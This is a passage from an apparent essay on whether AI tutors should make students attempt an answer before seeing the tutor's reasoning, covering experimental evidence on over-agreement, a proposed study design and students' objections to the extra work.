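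Two of the experiments included a weaker version of the idea. The button in the full-trace condition was supposed to give people time to form a tentative answer. That group had the worst calibration, though the change of model makes this hard to interpret. In the hiring experiment, everyone had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's, and visible reasoning still raised agreement. Deciding first may have reduced the effect without removing it, but every group decided first, so there was no comparison group to test this. Choosing "hire" also takes much less thought than explaining why, so neither experiment shows what would happen if students had to write out their reasoning.

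Research on learning gives a separate reason to ask students for an attempt first, but students can learn more and still misjudge how much they have learned. To test the proposal properly, researchers would have to vary both whether students write their own reasoning and whether they see the tutor's. They would also have to include some wrong answers from the tutor and compare students' predicted scores with their results on a later test taken without the tutor.

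Students would also have to accept the extra work. Feng and colleagues found in interviews that students short of time resisted having to answer questions before they could see a solution. They didn't object to thinking about the problem, but they wanted to decide for themselves when it was worth the time. One said that if she already knew how to do a problem, she wanted to get the answer down and move on. If a tutor makes her explain herself on every question, she may type a few words just to clear the screen, which would leave her very little to compare with the tutor's reasoning.
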